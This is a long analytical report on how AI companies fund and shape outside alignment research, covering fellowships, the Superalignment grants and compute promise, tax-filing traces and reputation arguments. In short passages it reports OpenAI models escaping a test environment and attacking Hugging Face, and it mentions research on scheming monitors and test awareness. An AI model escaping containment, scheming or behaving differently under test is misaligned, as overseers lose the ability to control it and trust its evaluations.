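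The MATS figures also depend on whom MATS counts. In early 2026 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS gives no cut-off date for the newer 75% figure, so it may include people who finished recently and are still looking for work.

In an older, more detailed survey from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those who had attended its first four programmes. Of these 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni in that category, including two who answered after the cut-off for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body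 of text, and one of these two described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The results may overstate the programme's success, because people whose careers have gone well are often more willing to answer questions about them.

The programmes also differ after the first few months. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue with funding for another 6 to 12 months, which gives them time to develop an idea that no company has asked for or to start an organisation. Anthropic mentions a possible extension, but a fellow without one must find a job or a new funder after four months, and Anthropic is the employer that knows the fellow's work best.

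Company researchers who mentor at MATS sometimes help create independent organisations. As a MATS fellow, Marius Hobbhahn worked with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and he went on to lead Apollo Research, an alignment organisation in London. He says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Hubinger also mentored Nina Panickssery, who joined Anthropic after her MATS fellowship in 2023. By 2026, Anthropic listed her as a potential mentor for its own fellows.

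Panickssery's case complicates the hiring explanation, because if Anthropic can meet and recruit researchers through MATS, where other donors pay most of the bills, it has less need for a fellowship of its own. Anthropic probably runs one anyway because it gives the company more control. At MATS, Anthropic shares the candidates with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many nonprofits. In its own programme, it sets the entry tests, supplies the mentors and is usually the first employer to see the results.

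### Does hiring these researchers help safety?

The fact that almost two-thirds of fellows don't join Anthropic is a weaker defense of the fellowship than it seems, because a company that ran a long job trial and kept the best third would produce the same pattern. Anthropic reports making offers to at most half of the fellows in previous cohorts, yet more than 35% of past fellows joined. If both figures describe the same people, at least 70% of those who received an offer accepted it, and most of those who didn't join never had an offer.

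The fellows whom Anthropic doesn't hire have still had four months of training and mentoring. Most have published something, and some now work at other safety organisations. A company that cared only about filling its own vacancies could have kept their work private and not helped them find jobs elsewhere.

A better reply is that hiring safety researchers may be good for safety. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, and somebody has to study them before release, using data and tools that outsiders lack. Kidd thinks much interpretability research doesn't need the newest models, because today's freely available models are as capable as the frontier models of a year or so ago. But he thinks research on whether a weak supervisor can control a strong system does need stronger models. For someone working on that problem, a job at Anthropic could be more useful than a grant.

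The value of a hire then depends on what the person does after joining. Resolution's founders worry that company researchers get pulled towards urgent near-term work. Kidd worries more generally that all safety work is also capabilities work. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, but which also made models far more useful and so helped set off the current race. Anyone convinced by these points should prefer that a talented fellow go to a nonprofit. But someone who expects Anthropic to build ever stronger models regardless, and thinks its safety team is too small, should be glad when the fellow stays.

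The more direct complaint from universities and nonprofits is that they can't match the pay. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, argue that academia is already losing out, and cite a reported offer from Meta to one researcher of $250 million over four years. That is an extreme case, but ordinary salaries are far apart too. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, so an Anthropic fellow receives more in four months than a postdoc does in twelve. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic's work on model organisms. The respondent's reasons included contributing directly to useful alignment research, gaining experience at a frontier company, and building savings.

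Pay at nonprofits varies more. Kidd believed that METR, which evaluates frontier models, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at the nonprofit FAR.AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000. He said safety researchers at frontier companies earn as much as their colleagues on other teams, so the financial sacrifice comes from working at a nonprofit rather than from working on safety. Nonprofits also can't offer shares, which puts them at a particular disadvantage when AI companies are rising in value.

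These pay gaps would exist without any fellowship. Anthropic doesn't publish where its fellows come from, but it aimed the pilot at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety. When a software engineer from a bank becomes a safety researcher at Anthropic, the field gains a researcher without any university losing one. If most fellows are like that, the programme adds to the supply of researchers even when Anthropic hires the best of them.

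The growth rates are more worrying for the rest of the field. Kidd cited an estimate that the number of people working on AI safety grows by about 25% a year, while Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling. If that continues, Anthropic's share of the field will rise quickly, wherever its recruits come from. The fellows who get offers from Anthropic are presumably among those most likely to found new teams a few years later, and Resolution already finds such founders scarce.

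## The case that the programmes buy reputation

Some critics think a frontier company gains reputation as soon as it announces a programme, before any fellow has published a paper or taken a job. On this view, outside funding costs the company almost nothing, and publicising it heavily earns the company credit for taking safety seriously. These critics think the company's internal decisions, such as which safety teams to keep and how much computing power to give them, don't justify that credit.

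The funding costs OpenAI little. Its annualised revenue reached about $40 billion in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. At that rate, its $7.5 million gift to The Alignment Project equals less than two hours of revenue.

The Next Web comes closest to making the whole argument. It described OpenAI's 2026 fellowship as a way to point outsiders towards safety questions while keeping them at arm's length, and contrasted this with rebuilding the safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that OpenAI's chief executive often tries to change the narrative when he is in trouble, but Marcus was discussing a new policy report, not the fellowship. The best-informed critic is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment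 team until 2024. He criticises how OpenAI treated its own researchers but doesn't object to outside grants.

### The comparison with tobacco

The academic version of this argument predates all six programmes. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as the public learned of the link between smoking and lung cancer, cigarette companies published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 could point to more than $130 million in funding for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

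Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually controlled the funding and turned down proposals that accepted that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. At a liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla identified four benefits that tobacco companies sought from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' decisions, influence over the questions individual scientists studied, and contact with sympathetic academics. They looked for signs of each in the technology industry. To measure the industry's reach, they collected the published CVs of research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and checked whether each had ever received a grant or award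 from one of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Faculty group | Directly funded, among those with known funding | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 118 |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 52 |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 16 |

The percentages leave out the 44% of the whole group whose CVs gave too little information. Including them could put the 52% figure anywhere from 29%, if none had company funding, to 73%, if all did. The table also gives little support to the idea that companies target their critics. Faculty who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company money than AI faculty in general, so the companies may simply have been paying for AI research.

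A broader measure also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study. By that measure, 84% of the faculty with known histories had a financial tie to the industry, as did 32 of the 33 who had written on ethics. But an internship is enough to count, so Mohamed Abdalla, who had interned at Google, would himself be counted as having a tie.

Abdalla and Abdalla also found ties to the companies in venues where researchers debate the field's direction. Of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. At NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation, and the remaining workshop featured the heads of AI at four large banks.

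The study doesn't show that any company set out to buy a reputation, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent. Historians know the tobacco companies' motives because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, and nobody has comparable documents from AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue instead that the money distorts research whatever the donor intends, because academics who need grants will adapt their questions to suit funders. That argument is about influence rather than reputation, and it could apply even to a company that had never thought about its image.

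The comparison with tobacco is also weaker for alignment than for the ethics research that Abdalla and Abdalla studied. The cigarette companies' lawyers rejected projects that assumed cigarettes were dangerous, whereas OpenAI's call for Superalignment proposals assumed that superhuman AI could be. A better parallel might be the basic cancer research that tobacco companies funded as a diversion when they couldn't blame lung cancer on something else. That research didn't threaten sales. A critic could say that research on superhuman AI similarly draws attention away from the products on sale today. That may be a fair criticism of some of the more theoretical grants, but it is hard to apply to the Tübingen project on test awareness, which could discredit the tests that companies cite when they release a model.

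Abdalla and Abdalla would tolerate company money for technical problems, but they want financial independence for anyone who studies how the companies' technology affects society. Alignment research spans both categories. A theorem about training is a technical result, but evidence that a company's model deceives its users bears directly on whether the company should be selling it.

The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016, is a closer parallel to today's pooled funds. Some nonprofit members concluded that they had no power in the partnership and that their names mainly served to make it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left after finding no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes. The Alignment Project gives its public partner much more power, since the UK AI Security Institute runs the selection.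 A pooled fund whose respected partner had no say over the money would deserve more suspicion.

Eric Schmidt, who co-funded the Superalignment grants and whose charity manages the multi-agent fund, appears in the study too. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Campaign for Accountability report that he once wrote to Congress about a paper without mentioning that Google, his former company, had funded it. Google dismissed the group's work, saying that Oracle, a rival, paid for it. Abdalla and Abdalla found it ironic that Google was applying their own principle.

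### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot, which it said was meant to support independent safety and alignment research and train new researchers. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July, seven weeks before the start. It welcomed social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists, and said research ability mattered more than credentials. The research priorities ranged from ethics and robustness to the oversight of AI agents. The announcement did not include the number of places or a total budget.

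OpenAI posted news of the fellowship on social media at 12:12 pm, a few hours after the *New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow himself pointed out the timing. According to The Next Web, he and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction and similar catastrophes, an OpenAI representative replied that it was not "like, a thing".

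The safety record was only part of the *New Yorker* article. It ran to 16,000 words, and its title asked whether Altman could be trusted (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) led with colleagues' private doubts about him and memos alleging deception. A research fellowship would have been an odd response to most of these concerns.

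OpenAI can't have invented the programme that morning, because it had already arranged desks at Constellation and was using a Constellation email address for applicants' questions. Constellation runs its own five-month programme, the *Astra Fellowship*, and a listing for it gives the same application deadline as OpenAI's, 3 May. OpenAI's term is almost as long. OpenAI probably planned its programme around Constellation's calendar, which would have taken weeks at least.

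A company can still move a finished announcement by a day or two, and OpenAI knew that an article was coming because the reporters had asked it for interviews. It is unclear whether it knew the publication date. The timing is therefore some evidence about how OpenAI chose the day, but almost none about why it created the fellowship.

Astra's terms can also be used to roughly estimate what OpenAI's programme costs. Constellation pays its fellows $8,400 a month and gives those doing empirical research about $15,000 a month for compute. Over five months, the stipend and compute together come to about $117,000 per person. If OpenAI offered similar terms to 20 people, the programme would cost about $2.3 million, which OpenAI takes in as revenue in half an hour. So the critics are right that a fellowship is a cheap way to get a headline. But OpenAI made little effort to attract attention, since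 it announced no large sum and no famous recipients.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from OpenAI's treatment of its own researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that share.

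OpenAI gave each team a computing budget and revised it every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. In the last case, OpenAI might not have broken its promise by the time it closed the team after ten months. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. If its computing power then grew fivefold, a fifth of the original amount would be 4% of the new total, probably much less than readers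 of the announcement expected.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Another said the team had lacked chips from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, however, complained under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

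Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the criticism as he resigned, and it matches what Kahn's sources said. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

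Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of models in development over theories about controlling future ones. This strategy is coherent and fits OpenAI's later argument for leaving theory to outsiders. But it doesn't explain why the company publicly promised a fifth of its chips to research on controlling future models and then, by these accounts, withheld them.

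OpenAI was taking applications for the Superalignment Fast Grants until February 2024. According to most of Kahn's sources, its own Superalignment team was having the most trouble getting chips in those same months. A critic would say that OpenAI gave outsiders money because it could easily spare it, and kept the chips because its products needed them. The grants may still have paid for useful work, but they carried the name of a project to which OpenAI was apparently unwilling to give chips, the resource that mattered most.

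### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI's later reorganisations are less damning than critics often suggest when they present them as the same story repeated. OpenAI did dissolve a team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. But the mission alignment team, which it disbanded in early 2026, was a group of seven set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web called the team the successor to Superalignment, but promoting a mission is not technical research on controlling models. A spokesperson told reporters that the team's members would do similar work in their new teams, according to Çıtak (2026).

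In July, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. The news looked especially bad because OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

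OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. It said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether the arrangement still amounts to a team.

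Brockman said the aim was "deeper integration" between safety, research and model development. A reasonable argument for this is that specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems earlier, and that engineers can ignore a separate team's reports. But product managers may then have more power over the people who are supposed to stop a release. Outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart which effect is larger.

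OpenAI also took an expensive precaution that summer. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had stopped training and announced new security rules after the Hugging Face attack. A two-week pause at a frontier company probably costs far more than the fellowship and the British gift combined. The pause may also have protected OpenAI's reputation, but the company had cheaper options if it only wanted to appear cautious.

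Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The deletion is embarrassing, but it is weaker evidence than any of the events above because a mission statement doesn't determine how OpenAI allocates staff or chips.

### Can reputation explain the programmes?

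The critics have a good case that OpenAI has promised more for safety than it delivered. Their further claim, that OpenAI and its rivals fund outsiders mainly for their image, rests almost entirely on evidence about OpenAI. Anthropic has never announced a total for its fellowship, although the programme has probably cost more than the headline sum for the Superalignment grants. Announcing that total would have been an obvious way to win praise if that were Anthropic's main aim.

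A company's desire for a good reputation is also weak evidence about the quality of the research it funds. The tobacco council paid eminent scientists for sound work because weak work would have impressed nobody. AI companies have a more demanding audience because they want to impress safety researchers, regulators and possible recruits, who can read the papers and will notice if the money goes to trivial projects. A company that wants their respect has to fund credible research, and may choose many of the same grantees as a company that wants the results.

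Alignment research is an obscure cause to the general public. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, gave $50 million to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets in 35 American states, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). That is almost seven times the gift to The Alignment Project. The groups may spend the money as they like and needn't use OpenAI's products, so the foundation gets no obvious research or recruits in return. The fund may be simple generosity, but it is also the kind of giving a company would choose if it wanted public goodwill.

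Small sums don't settle the matter either, since free-riding or caution about a new pilot would explain them just as well as a wish for inexpensive publicity. A pattern in the timing would be stronger evidence. Suppose a major critical story about a company appears on one working day in 20. A single launch has a 5% chance of falling on such a day by accident, but the chance for three launches in a row is only about 1 in 8,000. The test would have to count every safety announcement, including those on quiet days, because OpenAI makes so many announcements that a critic who looked only for coincidences would be sure to find some.

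Internal documents would be the most direct evidence, as they were for the tobacco industry. Messages about a programme's launch could show whether managers discussed research questions, hiring or press coverage, and whether they would have approved the same grant without an announcement. Without such documents, outsiders could look for support that a company gave quietly or continued after the publicity faded. They could also check whether outside grants rise when internal safety budgets fall, which would suggest the company was replacing expensive work with cheaper, more visible work.

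That last test needs figures that OpenAI hasn't published. The most useful would be the share of the company's total computing power that its own safety researchers used each year. The 2023 promise gave a percentage but no agreed way to measure it, so even team members couldn't say how much computing power they were owed.

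## How much of the announced money can be traced to researchers

Outside grants are better documented than internal computing budgets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which must file an annual tax return naming the American organisations to which it gives more than $5,000. Its 2024 return accounts for about half of the $10 million that OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced for the Superalignment Fast Grants. The other half is much harder to trace, though it may still have been paid.

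### From the Superalignment call to the payments

OpenAI opened the call in December 2023 and promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline, 18 February 2024. According to the University of Virginia, which received one of the grants, OpenAI chose 50 winners from 2,700 proposals. Judging that many in four weeks would have meant getting through nearly 100 a day. Fewer than 2% of applicants succeeded, compared with about 8% at The Alignment Project.

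OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 payments with the purpose "Superalignment Research Grant". They went to 12 universities and research institutes and to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
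| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan | $272,000 (payments of $170,000 and $102,000) |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
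| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

The largest payments were less than half the advertised maximum of $2 million. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money. The nonprofit also made eight payments for other purposes. All 22 payments add up to exactly the $7,610,333 it reported for grants in 2024, so no Superalignment grants that year can have been left off the list for being too small.

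The 14 payments probably represent 14 awards. The nonprofit listed Michigan's two grants on separate lines, so it seems to have recorded awards separately rather than totaling them by university. That leaves 36 of the 50 awards and $5.07 million of the $10 million missing, an average of about $141,000 per award. That average is close to the $150,000 student fellowship, so many of the missing awards may have been fellowships. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, perhaps for a student there.

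If OpenAI kept to its advertised minimum of $100,000 per award, the other 36 awards cost at least $3.6 million, which brings the whole programme to at least $8.5 million. This rough estimate assumes that the University of Virginia's count is right and that each payment was a single award. If so, OpenAI and Schmidt committed most of the money they announced, even though only half of it can be traced to researchers.

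### Who might have paid the other half

OpenAI had invited individual researchers to apply, but the nonprofit reported on the tax return that it had not given more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States, to foreign individuals or to foreign organisations. Any large award to a student personally, or to a university in Britain or Canada, must therefore have been paid by someone else or in another year.

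OpenAI's operating company and Schmidt may have split the cost. OpenAI's nonprofit received $5,023,159 in contributions in 2023, up from $1,611 in 2022, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. In 2024 contributions fell to $4,433. The public figures don't identify the donor, but the date and size would fit a gift of about $5 million from Schmidt for the new programme, and the forum commenter's claim that he paid at least half.

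Such a gift would have covered all 14 payments with about $96,000 left over. Schmidt would then have funded the traceable half of the programme, and OpenAI the half that is hard to trace. This is only a guess, because the 2023 contributions may have come from somebody else for another purpose, and the nonprofit's $18.6 million in net assets at the end of 2022 was enough to pay for the grants without a new donor.

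The nonprofit probably paid little, if any, of the remaining award money a year late, because almost all of its 2025 grants seem to have gone to community groups. The *New York Times* obtained its 2025 return, and an excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives a total of about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025. It planned to pay them by the end of that year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*.

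The difference is about $500,000, or perhaps $1 million if the *Times* rounded its figure down. Even if all of it went to Superalignment grantees, at least $4 million would remain untraced.

OpenAI may also have left some of the awards unpaid. It dissolved the Superalignment team three months after the deadline, and may then have lost interest in the grants named after the team. But dozens of researchers who had won money and never received it would probably have complained publicly. More likely, the operating company or Schmidt paid most of the remaining awards, or the programme ended up somewhat smaller than $10 million.

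The payments are evidence against the most cynical version of the reputation argument, that OpenAI cared only about the announcement. At least $4.9 million reached institutions, including several of the strongest computer science departments in the United States. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published the full list of winners, which is odd if it mainly wanted publicity, because a list that included Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford would have made an easy second press release. The simplest explanation may be that the team collapsed, and the people most likely to write the list had left or moved to other work.

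### The AI Safety Fund

The 2024 return also records a $1 million payment for the AI Safety Fund to Meridian Prime, the Brooklyn charity that administered the fund at the time. The subtitle of the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside the sum of over $10 million, which could be misread to mean that those four companies were paying all of it.

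Four philanthropic donors also contributed to the fund: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum lists the donors but not how much each gave. If the other three companies each matched OpenAI's $1 million, the philanthropists supplied about $6 million, more than half the fund. But the companies may well have given more. OpenAI could have made other payments through its operating company or in another year, and Google and Microsoft had far more money to give.

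The AI Safety Fund invited specific researchers to take part in its first round instead of holding an open competition. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the researchers' task as developing new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of frontier models. The fund would pay only for research on models already deployed. It promised to name the recipients on its website in July, but the announcement didn't give the number of grants or the amount of money.

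The second round, an open call covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December and named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They had received over $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each, but the Forum didn't publish the individual sums.

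Only some of this money paid for alignment research. Judging by the titles, three of the 11 projects clearly fit:

- Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.
- The Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute, is working on the oversight of networks of agents.
- The University of Toronto is studying whether sanctions can regulate the behaviour of groups of AI agents.

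FAR.AI's project, on the gap between models' safety and the strength of their adversaries, could count as alignment or security research. Most of the other projects concern biological threats or cyberattacks. For example, Caltech is developing an AI system to detect proteins that mimic dangerous biological agents, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.

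If all 11 grants were the same size, the three alignment projects received about $1.4 million. The fund described its purpose from the start as AI safety research and evaluation, so it did not mislead anyone by supporting the other projects.

The second round accounts for roughly half the fund. The rest covers the first round, any running costs and whatever money is left. The Frontier Model Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems, but doesn't say how much is left. Meridian Prime was a tax-exempt charity, so its tax returns may be the best place to find the first-round sums.

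### The OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars

OpenAI's nonprofit was a small funder in 2024, but 82% of its grant money, or $6.26 million, went to safety. That total covers the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The other 18% went to projects such as AI tutoring in schools and advice for small farmers. In 2025 safety's share could have been at most about 2%, because the community grants used nearly the whole budget.

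OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, started 2025 with about $14 million. After OpenAI restructured that October, the nonprofit held shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion by the end of the year, according to the *Times* excerpt. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The sum covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for helping society cope with the risks of more capable AI.

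A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. The Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the American rule that private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which for it would be more than $8 billion. Its wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI shares, which are harder to spend than cash.

The Foundation seems to be keeping its overall promise. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Approved grants may be paid over several years, but the amount already paid is many times larger than all the company programmes for outside alignment research described so far.

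The OpenAI Foundation doesn't appear to have published a total for its model safety grants by early December. The most useful figure is from June, when Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the Foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety, but Zaremba didn't say how the money would be divided. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, more than three times the announced size of the Superalignment programme, though there is no particular reason to think the split was even.

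A job advertisement suggests that this part of the programme was still at an early stage in the summer. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* sought a "founding grantmaker" to find and investigate projects and recommend grants to the board. The Foundation may already have made some model safety grants without a specialist, since Zaremba's team was finalising resilience grants in June. But a programme still looking for its first dedicated grantmaker is unlikely to have spent a large share of the $1 billion.

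"Model safety" is also broader than alignment. It includes research on how to interpret, align and control models, as well as independent testing and industry standards. To explain the wider scope, Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early staff thought making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, but the Foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. That view is defensible, especially for a charity with $167 billion, but the wider scope makes the headline figure a poor guide to how much alignment researchers will receive.

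### What the public records leave out

Tax returns show this much about OpenAI only because of its unusual history as a nonprofit. Most tax-exempt organisations must file Form 990, but ordinary companies don't. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's operating company can therefore pay a university or a fellow without the payment appearing on such a form. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, has no equivalent of the table of university payments.

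Even when a payment appears, the form may not identify the researcher or the project. It lists Berkeley but not the professor who received the grant, and the label "Superalignment Research Grant" doesn't describe the work. For grants to individuals, the form requires only the number of recipients and the total amount, not their names. Some of the money may also never reach the research team, because universities often keep part of a grant to pay for buildings and administration.

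The returns are also slow to appear. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025, about 21 months after the Superalignment deadline. If the Foundation keeps to that schedule, the full list of its 2026 grants will not appear until late 2027, by which time it may have spent several billion dollars more.

Companies could fill most of these gaps themselves, but they disclose different things, and none discloses enough to trace the money from the company to researchers. Anthropic publishes its fellows' stipend and compute budget but not its total spending or the number of fellows in each workstream. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship announcement referred readers to the application form for details of pay. Google's spending is difficult to identify because, as THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) points out, Google and DeepMind run many research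 placements that include some safety work but don't always label it as alignment. A student could spend six months of a placement on interpretability without outsiders knowing to count it.

Fellows may have good reasons to keep their names and stipends off a public list. Those reasons hardly apply to grants to university laboratories, where researchers normally disclose their funders anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a full list of The Alignment Project's 60 awardees, so a large pooled fund can name all its recipients.

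Without such lists, outsiders must rely on the recipients. Universities announce some grants, as Virginia did, and researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. Someone could search those acknowledgements for the missing 36 Superalignment awards, but the search would mostly find projects that produced a paper and miss those that failed, making the programme look more successful than it was.

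## Who chooses the research questions and what may be published

When a paper acknowledges funding from OpenAI, readers can't tell from that alone whether OpenAI suggested the topic or could have delayed publication. A funder can shape research by choosing the researchers, proposing the questions, limiting access to its models, or controlling what the researchers publish and who owns the results. The programmes differ most in who proposes the questions.

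| Programme | Who proposes topics | Who selects people or projects | Model access | Publication and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Applicants, with suggestions from OpenAI | OpenAI | No special access advertised | Grantees must make results public |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic's mentors; fellows choose and adapt | Anthropic | Mostly open models and public interfaces | Public output is the aim; no advertised terms on review or ownership |
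| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI sets priority areas | OpenAI | Credits, no internal access | Substantial output required; no advertised terms on review or ownership |
| AI Safety Fund | Applicants, within the fund's themes | The fund, by invitation at first and later by open call | Deployed models only | Public results; open licences preferred |
| The Alignment Project | Applicants, with help from government staff | A separate panel, though funders may also score | Cloud computing and credits | Grantees own results; the fund gets a licence |

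The multi-agent safety fund is harder to place in the table because each funder may attach its own conditions to the projects it backs.

### Choosing the people and the questions

Anthropic has the most influence over topics. Its fellows work on projects it describes as "aligned with our research priorities", and it was open about this at launch, when it said that supporting newcomers could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". Mentors pitch the ideas. The mid-2026 posting named 15 potential mentors, so a fellow may have dozens of ideas to choose from and can reshape the one they pick. But a fellow who wants to study something that interests none of the mentors has no obvious way to do it.

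Letting the company steer the choice of question helps beginners, who often choose questions that are too broad or have already been answered. Doctoral supervisors steer students in much the same way, but unlike the companies, they don't usually sell the product being studied.

OpenAI left the topics of its Superalignment grants more open. It listed several directions, including honesty and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but it also invited proposals on other subjects. With 2,700 proposals to choose from, it could get the research it preferred without asking applicants to revise their proposals.

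Applicants to The Alignment Project propose the topics and a separate panel judges them, but usefulness to companies can still count. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants to consider "how the research aligns with industry or regulatory needs". This wording doesn't by itself favour the companies, because a project that gave a regulator grounds to delay a product would satisfy it as well as one that helped a company release the product.

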